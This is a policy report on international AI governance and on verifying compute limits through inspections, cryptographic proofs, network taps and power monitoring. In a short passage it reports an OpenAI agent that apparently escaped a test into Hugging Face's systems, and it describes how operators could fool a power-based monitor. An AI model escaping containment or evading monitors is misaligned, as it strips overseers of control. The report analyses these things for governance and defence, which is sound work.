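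These tests are meant to improve testing methods, so no company passes or fails them. If two institutes run the same task on the same model and get different scores, they can check whether the translation, the software around the model or the grading caused the difference. A country that later wants to regulate can use a method that others have already tried. It will also find it harder to dismiss another member's result as the product of an unfamiliar test.

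The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has narrowed its ambitions and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* explains that the network has refocused on the science of evaluation. Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation* reports that Britain became coordinator around the time of a December 2025 meeting in San Diego. That meeting produced a "preliminary consensus" on automated tests, according to NIST (2026), the US standards agency, which also said that CAISI would continue to advocate for American interests in the network. The narrower remit may explain why the United States stays involved, since a body that only measures AI can't tell American companies what to do.

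China is not a member. Member institutes can download and test Chinese open-weight models without permission, but they need Chinese developers to give them access to anything unreleased.

### The UN's first Global Dialogue

Most countries belong to neither the G7 nor the network. The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025 to include them. eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* gives the Dialogue's purpose as discussing cooperation and sharing "best practices and lessons learned". The Dialogue has no power to make rules. Its first meeting, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, had more than 3,000 participants, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

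The delegates heard the UN scientific panel's warning about safeguards. The organisers had also received more than 1,500 written submissions, and ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026) reports that governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The two priorities overlap, because a ministry with no one able to test a model has to rely on what the developer or another government says about it.

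The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, who chaired the meeting, wrote a summary of it. The summary records what the two of them observed, so it commits no country to anything. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets out the four areas in which they saw agreement emerging:

- AI could do a great deal for development if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build up their own capacity.
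- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still affect which countries can develop and govern AI.
- Everyone involved must consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, at every stage of an AI system's life.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

Few if any governments would disagree with any of these. None of the four mentions weapons or hacking, or proposes that anyone check a developer's claims. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had asked for more. His four priorities, as reported by IISD, included "red lines" as well as safety. The South Centre, an organisation of developing countries, called for financing and measurable progress in its statement, *First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026).

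The next meeting is in New York in May 2027, and Switzerland will host the next summit in the Bletchley series the same year. Participants at an event straight after the Geneva meeting discussed concrete commitments that countries could advance before then, including red lines and a principle that AI must remain controllable, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026).

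### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

The United States and China, which have the most capable AI developers, have also been talking to each other. During President Trump's visit to China in May 2026, he and President Xi Jinping agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). After a second summit, in Washington in September, both governments published what they had agreed. The Chinese version, in Xinhuanet's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), includes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence", the Trump administration's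 preferred term.

Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) points out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it isn't clear what would be serious enough to warrant using the channel, or what each side would tell the other.

There is less written record of the third summit, in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and keep AI under human control. This is China's account of what its own president said, so it doesn't show that Trump agreed. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

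### What officials said

American officials described much more. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This exchange would be the most useful item for preventing misuse, but Xinhua's report on Shenzhen doesn't mention it. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports an agreement on "minimum guardrails" but doesn't explain what they are.

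The day after the summit, Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) includes two versions of the agreement from him. One requires human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and the other requires it before either side launches a "major military operation". A drone that selected and destroyed a single truck by itself would break the first version but perhaps not the second. Xinhua's account of the talks contains nothing about military decisions, and neither side has explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

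In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi set a precedent for this kind of understanding by affirming that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* explains that the two governments negotiated only when and how to announce this, since each had already decided on the policy for its own reasons. A promise like that needs little checking because neither side gains by breaking it. The same approach won't work for hacking, because both governments have strong reasons to keep using whatever works.

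The incident channel has a similar limit. When Anthropic discovered the espionage campaign of September 2025, it blamed a group it believed had Chinese state sponsorship. An American official using the channel would have reported the attack to the government suspected of ordering it. The channel would be more useful against a criminal gang that threatened both countries, or after an accident. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, argues for keeping in contact by citing an accident in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped from a test and got into Hugging Face's systems. The centre also complains that China has not yet set out a clear public agenda for the dialogue, which has left the United States to shape much of it.

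Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. They could make the channel much more useful by publishing a short list of the incidents each side must report and how quickly.

### What forums achieve without enforcement

These agreements are useful even though nobody can enforce them, because a voluntary text can be ready in time to influence what people do next. Governments needed 13 years of talks before they agreed even to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, while AI developers release new models every few months. The Seoul commitments gave companies a format for safety frameworks two years before California made large developers publish one, so legislators could require something that already existed.

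Forums also give governments evidence they could not collect themselves. Few countries could produce their own version of Bengio's report, and ministers who read it do not have to rely on briefings from companies that want to sell to their ministries. Kenya has taken part in joint tests with Britain and Japan. In Geneva, countries that will never train a frontier model could say what they need from the countries that do.

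No forum can see what customers ask a model, so none could have noticed the rocket software in Yemen or the fake journalists working for Iran. The forums also do little for a country harmed by misuse of a foreign company's AI. The people who could trace the accounts behind the fake recording in Bolivia worked for OpenAI, and Australia learned of the Medicare break-in only when the company reported it. The new incident channel connects only Washington and Beijing, and no agreement from the other forums requires a company or its home government to warn a third country. The delegates in New York could take a modest step by agreeing on a list of official contacts and a deadline for contacting them.

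## Verifying commitments between countries

A country has little reason to restrain its own AI developers if a rival could promise to do the same and secretly break the promise. Existing international agreements don't solve this, because no outsider checks whether anyone keeps them. The American think tank IFP reports that in July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. IFP advises Washington to use its new dialogue with Beijing to prepare ways of verifying such limits. Most of these methods are meant to enforce limits on AI development, so they may do much less to stop people from misusing AI.

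### Turning a promise into a claim

A verifiable promise states whom it binds, what they may not do and how an outsider would measure compliance. Inspectors could not verify compliance with President Xi's call in November to keep AI under human control. A promise such as "we will prevent dangerous AI" could be made verifiable by changing it to "nobody in our country will train a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP without telling you 60 days in advance".

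Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* gives three more examples. A country might claim that certain chips only run finished models (inference) and never train new ones. It might also claim that the model on those chips is the one that passed particular tests, or that a training run uses the agreed code and data. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, so it stands to gain if governments want such claims verified.

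Test results can support a commitment between countries only if both sides accept the tests. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a Chinese critique of American AI policy, Dong objects that judgements about models such as Anthropic's Mythos rest mainly on standards that US institutions wrote for US products. A government that shares this view won't be reassured when a model passes an American test, and Washington would probably distrust a Chinese one. Amounts of computing are easier to agree on because both sides count FLOP the same way.

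Inspectors also have to establish that the data centres a country has declared are doing what it says, and that no undeclared ones are breaking the rules. The second is much harder to show, because inspecting every declared data centre does not prove that there are no others.

### Three ways to check a declared data centre

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, Safe AI Forum, 24 November 2026) discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches. It describes the three as complementary and the methods as varying in maturity. The table groups the main methods by approach.

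| Approach | What inspectors see | What stays secret | How ready it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight-based | Buildings, chips, documents and staff | Whatever the host can keep out of sight | Possible now, but reveals little about what the chips compute |
| Proof-based | Proof that a particular statement is true | Model weights and customers' data | Possible on a limited scale; doubtful against a hostile state |
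| Infrastructure-based | Readings from power meters and network cables | Most of the content of the computation | Pilots on racks of chips |

Under human oversight, a country declares its data centres, and inspectors visit them, count the chips, compare the work logs with the declaration and interview engineers. Intelligence agencies separately look for anything that contradicts the declaration. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 study from Oxford University, Harack, Trager and colleagues expect that governments could set up these human checks comparatively quickly, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

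The main difficulty, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's study, is that an inspector standing beside a computer can learn "essentially nothing" about its computations without special tools. After counting 30,000 chips, the inspector would still not know whether they had been used for the past three months to train a model or to answer customers' queries.

Governments could begin with the chips they export. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) describe checks they think are feasible in about a year. These would establish whether a chip is where it should be, whether its buyer is legitimate and whether anyone is using the chip for a prohibited purpose. The US Commerce Department, the exporter or an accredited auditor could carry them out. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that the same methods could help monitor a future agreement,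 although export checks would reveal little about chips that China makes for itself.

To prove which model produced its answers, the operator of a data centre first gives inspectors a cryptographic commitment to the model, a short string calculated from the weights that in practice no other file would produce. The operator also commits to a record of the model's answers. Inspectors then pick some answers at random, and the operator uses a zero-knowledge proof to show that the committed model produced them, without revealing the weights. Lawfare describes the general principle as running agreed code on private data in a way that lets the other side trust the result.

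The best such proofs for language models were thousands of times slower than running the model normally, according to *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026). Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) introduced FlashProve, a system for proving which model produced a response, and suggested that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development.

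Inspectors may be able to rely on proofs that take a lot of computing, because they only have to check a sample of an operator's recorded answers. If the operator secretly uses a forbidden model for 1 per cent of those answers, inspectors who check 300 at random have a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one. Even if each proof took 5,000 times as much computing as the answer itself, all 300 would take only as much as 1.5 million ordinary answers, which a very large service can produce in minutes. However, an operator can avoid detection by leaving answers out of the record, because nobody will ask for proofs of those.

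Another method, confidential computing, uses chips that can process data without revealing it to the people running them. One government could supply secret test questions and the other a secret model, and both would see only the score. Some recent Nvidia chips have this feature. However, the UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that the protection is unlikely to withstand every attack a state could attempt. For the most sensitive calculations, Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that rival governments would build and guard together.

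**Infrastructure.** In this approach, inspectors attach equipment to the data centre. A network tap records a fingerprint of the data passing through a cable. Inspectors later choose some of the recorded work, rerun it in a sealed auditing system and compare the fingerprints. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* sets out a design with taps and an auditing system that doesn't require a chip both countries trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) is about recording everything that enters or leaves a group of AI computers. This would help with the answers missing from an operator's record, because the operator would still have to send them through a tapped cable.

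Electricity use can also reveal what a chip is doing. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by a GPU, the type of chip on which most AI runs. A program learned the pattern of permitted work (running models or sitting idle) so that it could flag anything else. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the time windows containing training, even when Kimpson disguised the training in five ways. It also detected all 188 episodes in which training alternated with permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

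The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. At that rate, 30,000 chips would set off about 80,000 false alarms a day. But a single alarm is too little evidence for a reliable rate, and inspectors looking for a training run that lasts months could ignore alarms that last seconds. Kimpson also found a more serious weakness. If the operator secretly trains a model while the program is learning what permitted work looks like, the program can later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors would therefore have to control the initial recording of permitted work themselves.

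Taps and meters are easier to introduce because they sit outside the chip. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and install such devices in as little as several months of focused work. New features inside chips would take years and might need help from Nvidia and its Chinese competitor Huawei. Each government would also worry that the other had hidden a spying function in the chip, and nobody can examine the full structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it.

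Experts disagree widely about whether hardware checks between rival states can work. According to the UN board, optimists estimate that reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists think it is impossible. The current pilots are too small to settle this. Amodo is testing taps and reruns on one rack of Nvidia chips. Lucid Computing, a start-up, has fitted racks with verification equipment for a government-funded team to attack, and that team publishes both failures and successes.

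A treaty could still come before the verification tools are ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a pause on training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to reopen for permitted work.

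Much of the recent work aims to show that chips are running only approved models, which would suit a complete pause on training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against relying on this alone. Checking that training stays within an agreed limit is probably harder, but it would let some training continue, which governments may accept more readily than a ban.

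### Why inspectors start with chips

An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Anyone can copy data and algorithms onto a drive and carry it over a border, but computing power depends on chips, which are physical objects. The UN board notes that frontier AI requires these chips, that large collections of them are easy to detect, and that governments can count them and restrict who gets them.

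Very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. According to the UN board's June 2025 brief, one company, TSMC of Taiwan, made about 90 per cent of them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that only three firms produce the high-speed memory these chips use and that only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing the chips. Inspectors could follow new chips from a handful of factories to the data centres that install them.

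Take a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law. Suppose each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 manages at 40 per cent of its peak speed. The run then needs

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds

There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. The next table shows how long the run would take at sites of different sizes, using Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate that 10,000 such chips draw about 10 megawatts.

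| Chips at the site | Time needed | Power | Could a satellite identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 96 days | 30 MW | Probably, unless someone hides it well |
| 10,000 | 289 days | 10 MW | Probably, unless someone hides it |
| 1,000 | 8 years | 1 MW | With difficulty |
| 100 | 79 years | 0.1 MW | No |

Large sites stand out because of their cooling equipment. A program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that the 10-megawatt limit comes from this one analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. A site with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container and looks like any other building with air conditioning.

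According to the table, one small site alone would take decades to finish the run, but a government might link 300 containers of 100 chips each. It would also need to obtain the chips. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in one count, researchers had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. Gathered in one place, those chips could finish the run in three days. It is unlikely that anyone has gathered them all, but a smaller hidden project would need only a fraction of them.

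Committing a crime with a finished model takes far less computing power than training one. Eight chips can run many capable models, and using them for a month takes about 240 chip-days, one twelve-thousandth of what the training run needs. The eight chips draw about as much power as three or four electric kettles. Counting chips, like checking customers at cloud companies, therefore does far more to stop people from training a dangerous model than from using one.

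### What the Oxford study found

Harack and colleagues examined five families of agreement. States can transfer knowledge, transfer resources, pool resources, prepare for emergencies or regulate AI. To avoid conclusions that depend on good luck, the study made four pessimistic assumptions:

- Developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency.
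- Better algorithms may quickly increase what a given amount of computing can achieve.
- Armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work.
- Treaties may have to cover even that secret work.

The study rated an example from each family and a second one, weapons, under regulation.

| Agreement | Verifiable today? | Verifiable after five years of serious effort? |
|---|---|---|
| Share knowledge of AI risks | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
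| Share AI chips | Yes, if the sender accepts the risk of misuse | Same |
| Pool resources for a common goal | Yes | Yes |
| Detect and respond to computing emergencies | No | Maybe |
| Regulate computing in data centres | No | Yes |
| Regulate AI-enabled weapons | Very limited | Limited |

Existing hardware can therefore verify only agreements that don't require anyone to stop doing something. The first two are also subject to a major condition. A country that sends chips abroad can confirm that they arrived, but according to the study, the risk that the recipient will later misuse them will probably continue to limit such deals, even with better tools.

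The most encouraging result is that rules for data centres could become verifiable even under such unfavourable assumptions. But the five years start only when governments make a serious effort, and small pilots a year and a half after the study hardly count as one. For military AI, the study found a political obstacle as well as a technical one, because few armed forces would let a rival examine the software in their drones.

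### The most demanding design

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its verification research explains that a halt requires knowing where AI chips are, how people use them and what the resulting models can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn this into a draft treaty led by the United States and China:

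- Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval and monitoring.
- Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access.
- Research that could lead towards superintelligence or defeat the inspections is illegal. Governments check this through intelligence work, interviews with researchers and whistleblowers.
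- A country that breaks the rules faces diplomatic pressure, then sanctions and possibly stronger measures to disrupt its work.

The halt could last for decades. The training limit is one-hundredth of California's threshold, and models such as DeepSeek-R1 already exceed it. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

The exemption for small owners looks safe because, at the speed assumed earlier, 16 chips would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. However, 100 chips would take only 289 days, and a site that small fits in a container that satellites can't pick out. Inspectors would have to find it through sales records, informants or spies. The draft provides for all of these, but they would have to work almost perfectly. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of such agreements most likely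 to fail as the limit falls. Two of the other proposals they reviewed set their limit at 10²⁷ FLOP, which would be far easier to police.

The ban on research is the most controversial part. Scher and colleagues dislike it, but argue that a limit on computing would soon lose its effect without it. They cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds every year. If that continued for five years, a permitted run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. They think checking for banned research is practical because at most tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. This seems optimistic now that AI speeds up the research, since a small team with many AI agents gives inspectors fewer people to interview.

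Critics also worry that if governments can track chips and scientists, they could use the same tools for repression. Scher and colleagues accept this danger but consider it smaller than the danger of letting one company or state control a superintelligence. Their argument is less convincing to someone who expects superintelligence to be decades away, because that person would be accepting heavy surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

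Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal has little chance of being adopted soon. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions as political support grows. Brookings argues that the US–China talks should remain a modest exchange of technical practices and should not seek an arms-control deal or cover export controls or open-source policy. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware, talent and military uses leaves any such talks vulnerable to disputes about intent, access and verification. A modest exchange is much more likely to survive those disputes, but it would not give either government a way to detect cheating by the other.

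### What nuclear and chemical inspectors can teach

Arms control shows that rivals can agree to inspections when the tools exist. According to Harack and colleagues, new methods of verifying missiles helped make possible the 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Amodo cites another precedent, the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which each country let the other's scientists measure a nuclear explosion at its test site. American and Chinese engineers could test network taps together in the same way, long before their governments agree on any limits.

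Tracking AI chips from the factory applies the same idea as nuclear inspection, which also starts with a scarce material. Nuclear inspectors keep accounts of uranium and plutonium, put seals on containers and check that the totals match.

The comparison fails once a model exists. If someone steals eight kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for a bomb, the accounts no longer balance. But if a spy copies a model's weights, inspectors find nothing missing because the developer still has every file. It is equally hard to prove that a model has been destroyed. In 2023, international inspectors confirmed the destruction of the last chemical weapons that treaty members had declared. An AI developer could prove that it had wiped a particular computer's memory, one of the techniques on Amodo's list, but another copy might be stored elsewhere.

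Chemical inspection is the closer parallel in one respect, because thousands of ordinary factories handle chemicals that could also go into weapons. Its record shows how much inspection depends on honest declarations. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and handed over its declared stockpile, but international investigators held its government responsible for a sarin attack in 2017. The convention also lets any member demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the treaty's first 25 years, perhaps because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing. The MIRI draft includes surprise inspections too, and governments might be just as reluctant to request them.

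Inspections can also reveal secrets. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the Iraqi military. Inspectors at an AI data centre might learn even more, because it can hold a company's most valuable model alongside its customers' private conversations. The UN board warns that even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal strategic information. A rival could use the location to plan sabotage. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that accusations of AI theft already strain relations between the two countries, so neither will readily give the other access to its model weights.

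This is why so much of the technical work aims to give inspectors only a yes or no answer. Harack and colleagues also suggest that governments could immediately start keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment, so that inspectors could visit the data centres without seeing the equipment.

### Which misuse this could reduce

If governments could verify a limit on training, the clearest benefit would be delay. Models much better than today's at hacking or biology would arrive later, and criminals would get them later too. Everyone else would also wait longer for any good those models could do.

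Verification could also confirm that a foreign developer keeps its safeguards switched on. If the developer cryptographically committed to its filters as well as its model, it could in principle prove that a random sample of answers had passed through both. A government whose citizens use a foreign chatbot would then have more than the company's word to rely on. An agreement by a country not to let its companies publish the weights of certain models would hardly need inspectors, because anyone could see when a company broke the rule, although by then it would be too late to get the model back.

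These methods would not have caught the group that used Claude to target about 30 organisations in 2025 and breached a handful of them. The hackers used an approved model running where it was supposed to run. An inspector with perfect tools would have confirmed that Claude had produced every answer and that nobody was secretly training a new model. Proof of which model gave an answer does not show what the customer intended to do with that answer.

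Hacking by states is the hardest case for verification. Harack and colleagues consider a robust agreement not to make cyberweapons infeasible, because a state can develop and store them in secret and its victims often can't tell who attacked them. A government could sign a treaty limiting training, open all its large data centres to inspectors and obey every rule there, while its intelligence service hacked other countries using a stolen or downloaded model running on eight chips in an office.

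## How early and how strict the checks should be

Once someone is running a stolen or downloaded model on eight chips in an office, nobody else can do much about it. Supporters of proactive verification therefore want the checks to come earlier, before a developer releases a model or anyone does harm with it. Their argument has four premises:

1. Some of the harm that people could do with advanced AI is permanent.
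2. Developers can't recall a model's weights after publishing them.
3. AI capabilities change faster than laws do.
4. Independent tests before release would prevent enough harm to justify the delay.

If all four are true, governments should require the tests.

An epidemic would do permanent harm, but the harm from most recorded misuse is easier to repair. A bank can refund the victim of a phishing email, and the Bolivian government could deny the fake recording about La Paz's water. The premise about weights applies to open-weight and stolen models, but a company that sells access through its own service can withdraw a model in an afternoon, though it can't take back what customers have learned from it.

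The law is slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only in August 2026. Detailed tests written into a statute would therefore quickly go out of date. It would be better to give a regulator the power to demand tests and let specialists revise them every few months.

The last premise is the hardest to establish, and without it governments could rely on punishing misuse afterwards. The main reason not to is that the threat of a lawsuit makes companies careful only if they could pay for the damage and the victims could find out who caused it, as the legal economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). No AI company could compensate the victims of a pandemic, and investigators might never learn which model the attacker had used. Lawsuits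 work better for smaller harms that are easy to trace.

### What speakers told the Security Council

The UN Security Council debated AI on 24 September 2025 and again on 23 September 2026. France called the second meeting, arguing that AI makes it easier to obtain knowledge of hacking, biology and chemistry with both peaceful and harmful uses. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the second meeting was the Council's first specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI.

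The table's sources for the first debate are the United Nations' *‘Innovation Must Serve Humanity — Not Undermine It’, Cautions Secretary-General*, a machine transcript titled *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (United Nations, 2025), and an analysis by the Stimson Center, an American think tank. Its sources for the second are Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) and *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026).

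| Speaker | September 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Countries that don't trust each other need technology to verify agreements | Countries need a common definition of AI incidents and a shared way to report them |
| United States | Rejects "centralized control" by international bodies | Rapid progress is no reason to pause |
| China | Countries should reach a consensus on global AI governance | Development and safety deserve equal weight |
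| Britain | The only way forward is "resilience" | People will get AI's enormous benefits only with regulation in place |
| Russia | The Council would duplicate other bodies' work | Each state should decide on its own controls |
| AI company leaders | Did not brief the Council | Countries need common standards, including for reporting incidents |

Britain changed its emphasis the most. In 2025 its deputy prime minister, David Lammy, talked about learning to use AI and embedding it safely in society. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year later the foreign secretary made regulation a condition of getting the benefits, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham was seeking global rules, which President Trump rejects, through the G20.

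Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that companies should not build a system without strong evidence that they can align it, monitor it and keep it safe, a stricter requirement than a test before release. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quotes him as adding that the most important decisions "cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone". His requirement would amount to verification only if someone outside the company judged the evidence.

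Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed evaluation and verification systems that would let states assess frontier models for themselves and check whether others were keeping their commitments. He also wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. A ban like this would add little by itself. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 already prohibits developing these weapons by any means, and it has no inspectors.

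Clément Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, asked for openness rather than strict controls, even though an AI agent had attacked his company in July. He suggested requiring companies to share the full record of what their agents did, and he warned against letting frightening stories drive decisions. Such records would help defenders after an attack, but they would not stop a dangerous model from reaching the public.

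The United States objects to global control of AI, but not to every government check. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Trump had told the General Assembly the day before that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). Trump also said that his government would watch the technology closely.

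IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) reports that in June a State Department official, Jacob Helberg, urged governments to approach AI "through the lens of opportunity" rather than restriction. The same administration objects to others controlling American AI but does some checking of its own. It had restricted two of Anthropic's models that month, and it asks developers for early access to others.

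China's position has the opposite tension. It called for shared global governance at the 2026 meeting, according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). It also already assesses many AI services before they open to the Chinese public. But a shared system would have to let foreigners examine Chinese models, and the principles of consensus and equal weight for development and safety don't commit China to allowing that.

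### A release rule from Geneva

Two days before the 2026 meeting, Rebecca Finlay, who heads the nonprofit Partnership on AI, and Paula Bogantes Zamora, Costa Rica's science and technology minister, made a more specific proposal. They had led the work on safe AI at the UN's Geneva dialogue in July. In *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026), they argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds for what the systems can do. They also call for developers to publish their safety protocols and for incidents to be monitored and reported after release.

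This improves on Altman's version because an outsider runs the test and everyone knows the pass mark beforehand. Getting governments to agree on the pass mark is difficult, and they failed to do so after the Seoul summit.

Finlay and Bogantes Zamora want the UN to start with a common baseline built from existing texts, including the G7 code, the Seoul commitments and the technical standards that engineers use. Most of these texts don't set a level at which a model fails, but a baseline would at least help governments compare their results.

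The pair also want a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and the diplomats, and money to help poorer countries take part. They call their recommendations to the UN "no regret" actions, meaning steps with no downside. That seems fair for these three, which are cheap. The release rule does have a downside, because people can't use a model while somebody is testing it.

### What a month's delay has to buy

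Suppose that testing a model delays its release by a month, which costs society *C*. The test has a probability *p* of averting a disaster that would cost *L*. The delay pays for itself on average if

*pL* > *C*, or *L* > *C*/*p*

If the month costs $1 billion and the probability is 1 per cent, the disaster has to cost more than $100 billion. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured either.

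Tests also raise false alarms. Suppose a false alarm keeps a harmless model off the market for six more months, at the same cost of $1 billion a month. If one review in five ends this way, false alarms add an average of $1.2 billion to the cost of each review. The next table shows how large the disaster has to be under different assumptions.

| Chance that the test averts a disaster | No false alarms | One review in five | One review in two |
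|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $22 billion | $40 billion |
| 1% | $100 billion | $220 billion | $400 billion |
| 0.1% | $1 trillion | $2.2 trillion | $4 trillion |
| 0.01% | $10 trillion | $22 trillion | $40 trillion |

The case for a mandatory delay is much stronger for biology than for ordinary hacking, because a pandemic can do far more damage. The White House estimated that NotPetya, malware that Russian military hackers released in 2017, did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that Covid-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If one review in five raises a false alarm, a test would need a 22 per cent chance of averting another NotPetya to be worth the delay. For a pandemic on the scale of Covid-19, about one chance in 7,000 would be enough.

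Nobody knows *p*. It is the product of three probabilities: that someone would use the unchecked model to cause the disaster, that the test reveals the danger, and that acting on the result prevents the disaster. Values of 5, 50 and 40 per cent give the 1 per cent in the example. A pessimist about testing might choose 1, 30 and 10 per cent, which gives 0.03 per cent. An optimist might choose 10, 80 and 80 per cent, which gives 6.4 per cent. If the test gave no false alarms, the pessimist would accept the delay only for disasters costing more than $3.3 trillion, and the optimist for those costing more than $16 billion.

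Better research could narrow the estimate of what share of dangers a test finds, because testers can plant known dangers and count how many the test catches. The other two estimates depend on what criminals want and what other models they could use.

The 1 per cent chance of averting a disaster also has to apply to each review. If developers release 20 leading models a year and delay each by a month, the delays cost $20 billion, not counting false alarms. If all 20 reviews together had only a 1 per cent chance of averting a disaster that year, the disaster would have to cost more than $2 trillion to justify the delays.

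A government might still pay more for checks than the average losses justify, just as people insure their houses even though insurers make a profit. A country can recover from an ordinary loss and try a different policy, but it might not recover from a sufficiently deadly epidemic.

### Benefits that come late

Delay can also cause permanent losses, because patients may die before a treatment arrives. Amodei told the Security Council that a molecular machine Anthropic had announced might be a new way of editing genes. If such discoveries depend on the newest models, releasing those models more slowly could delay treatments.

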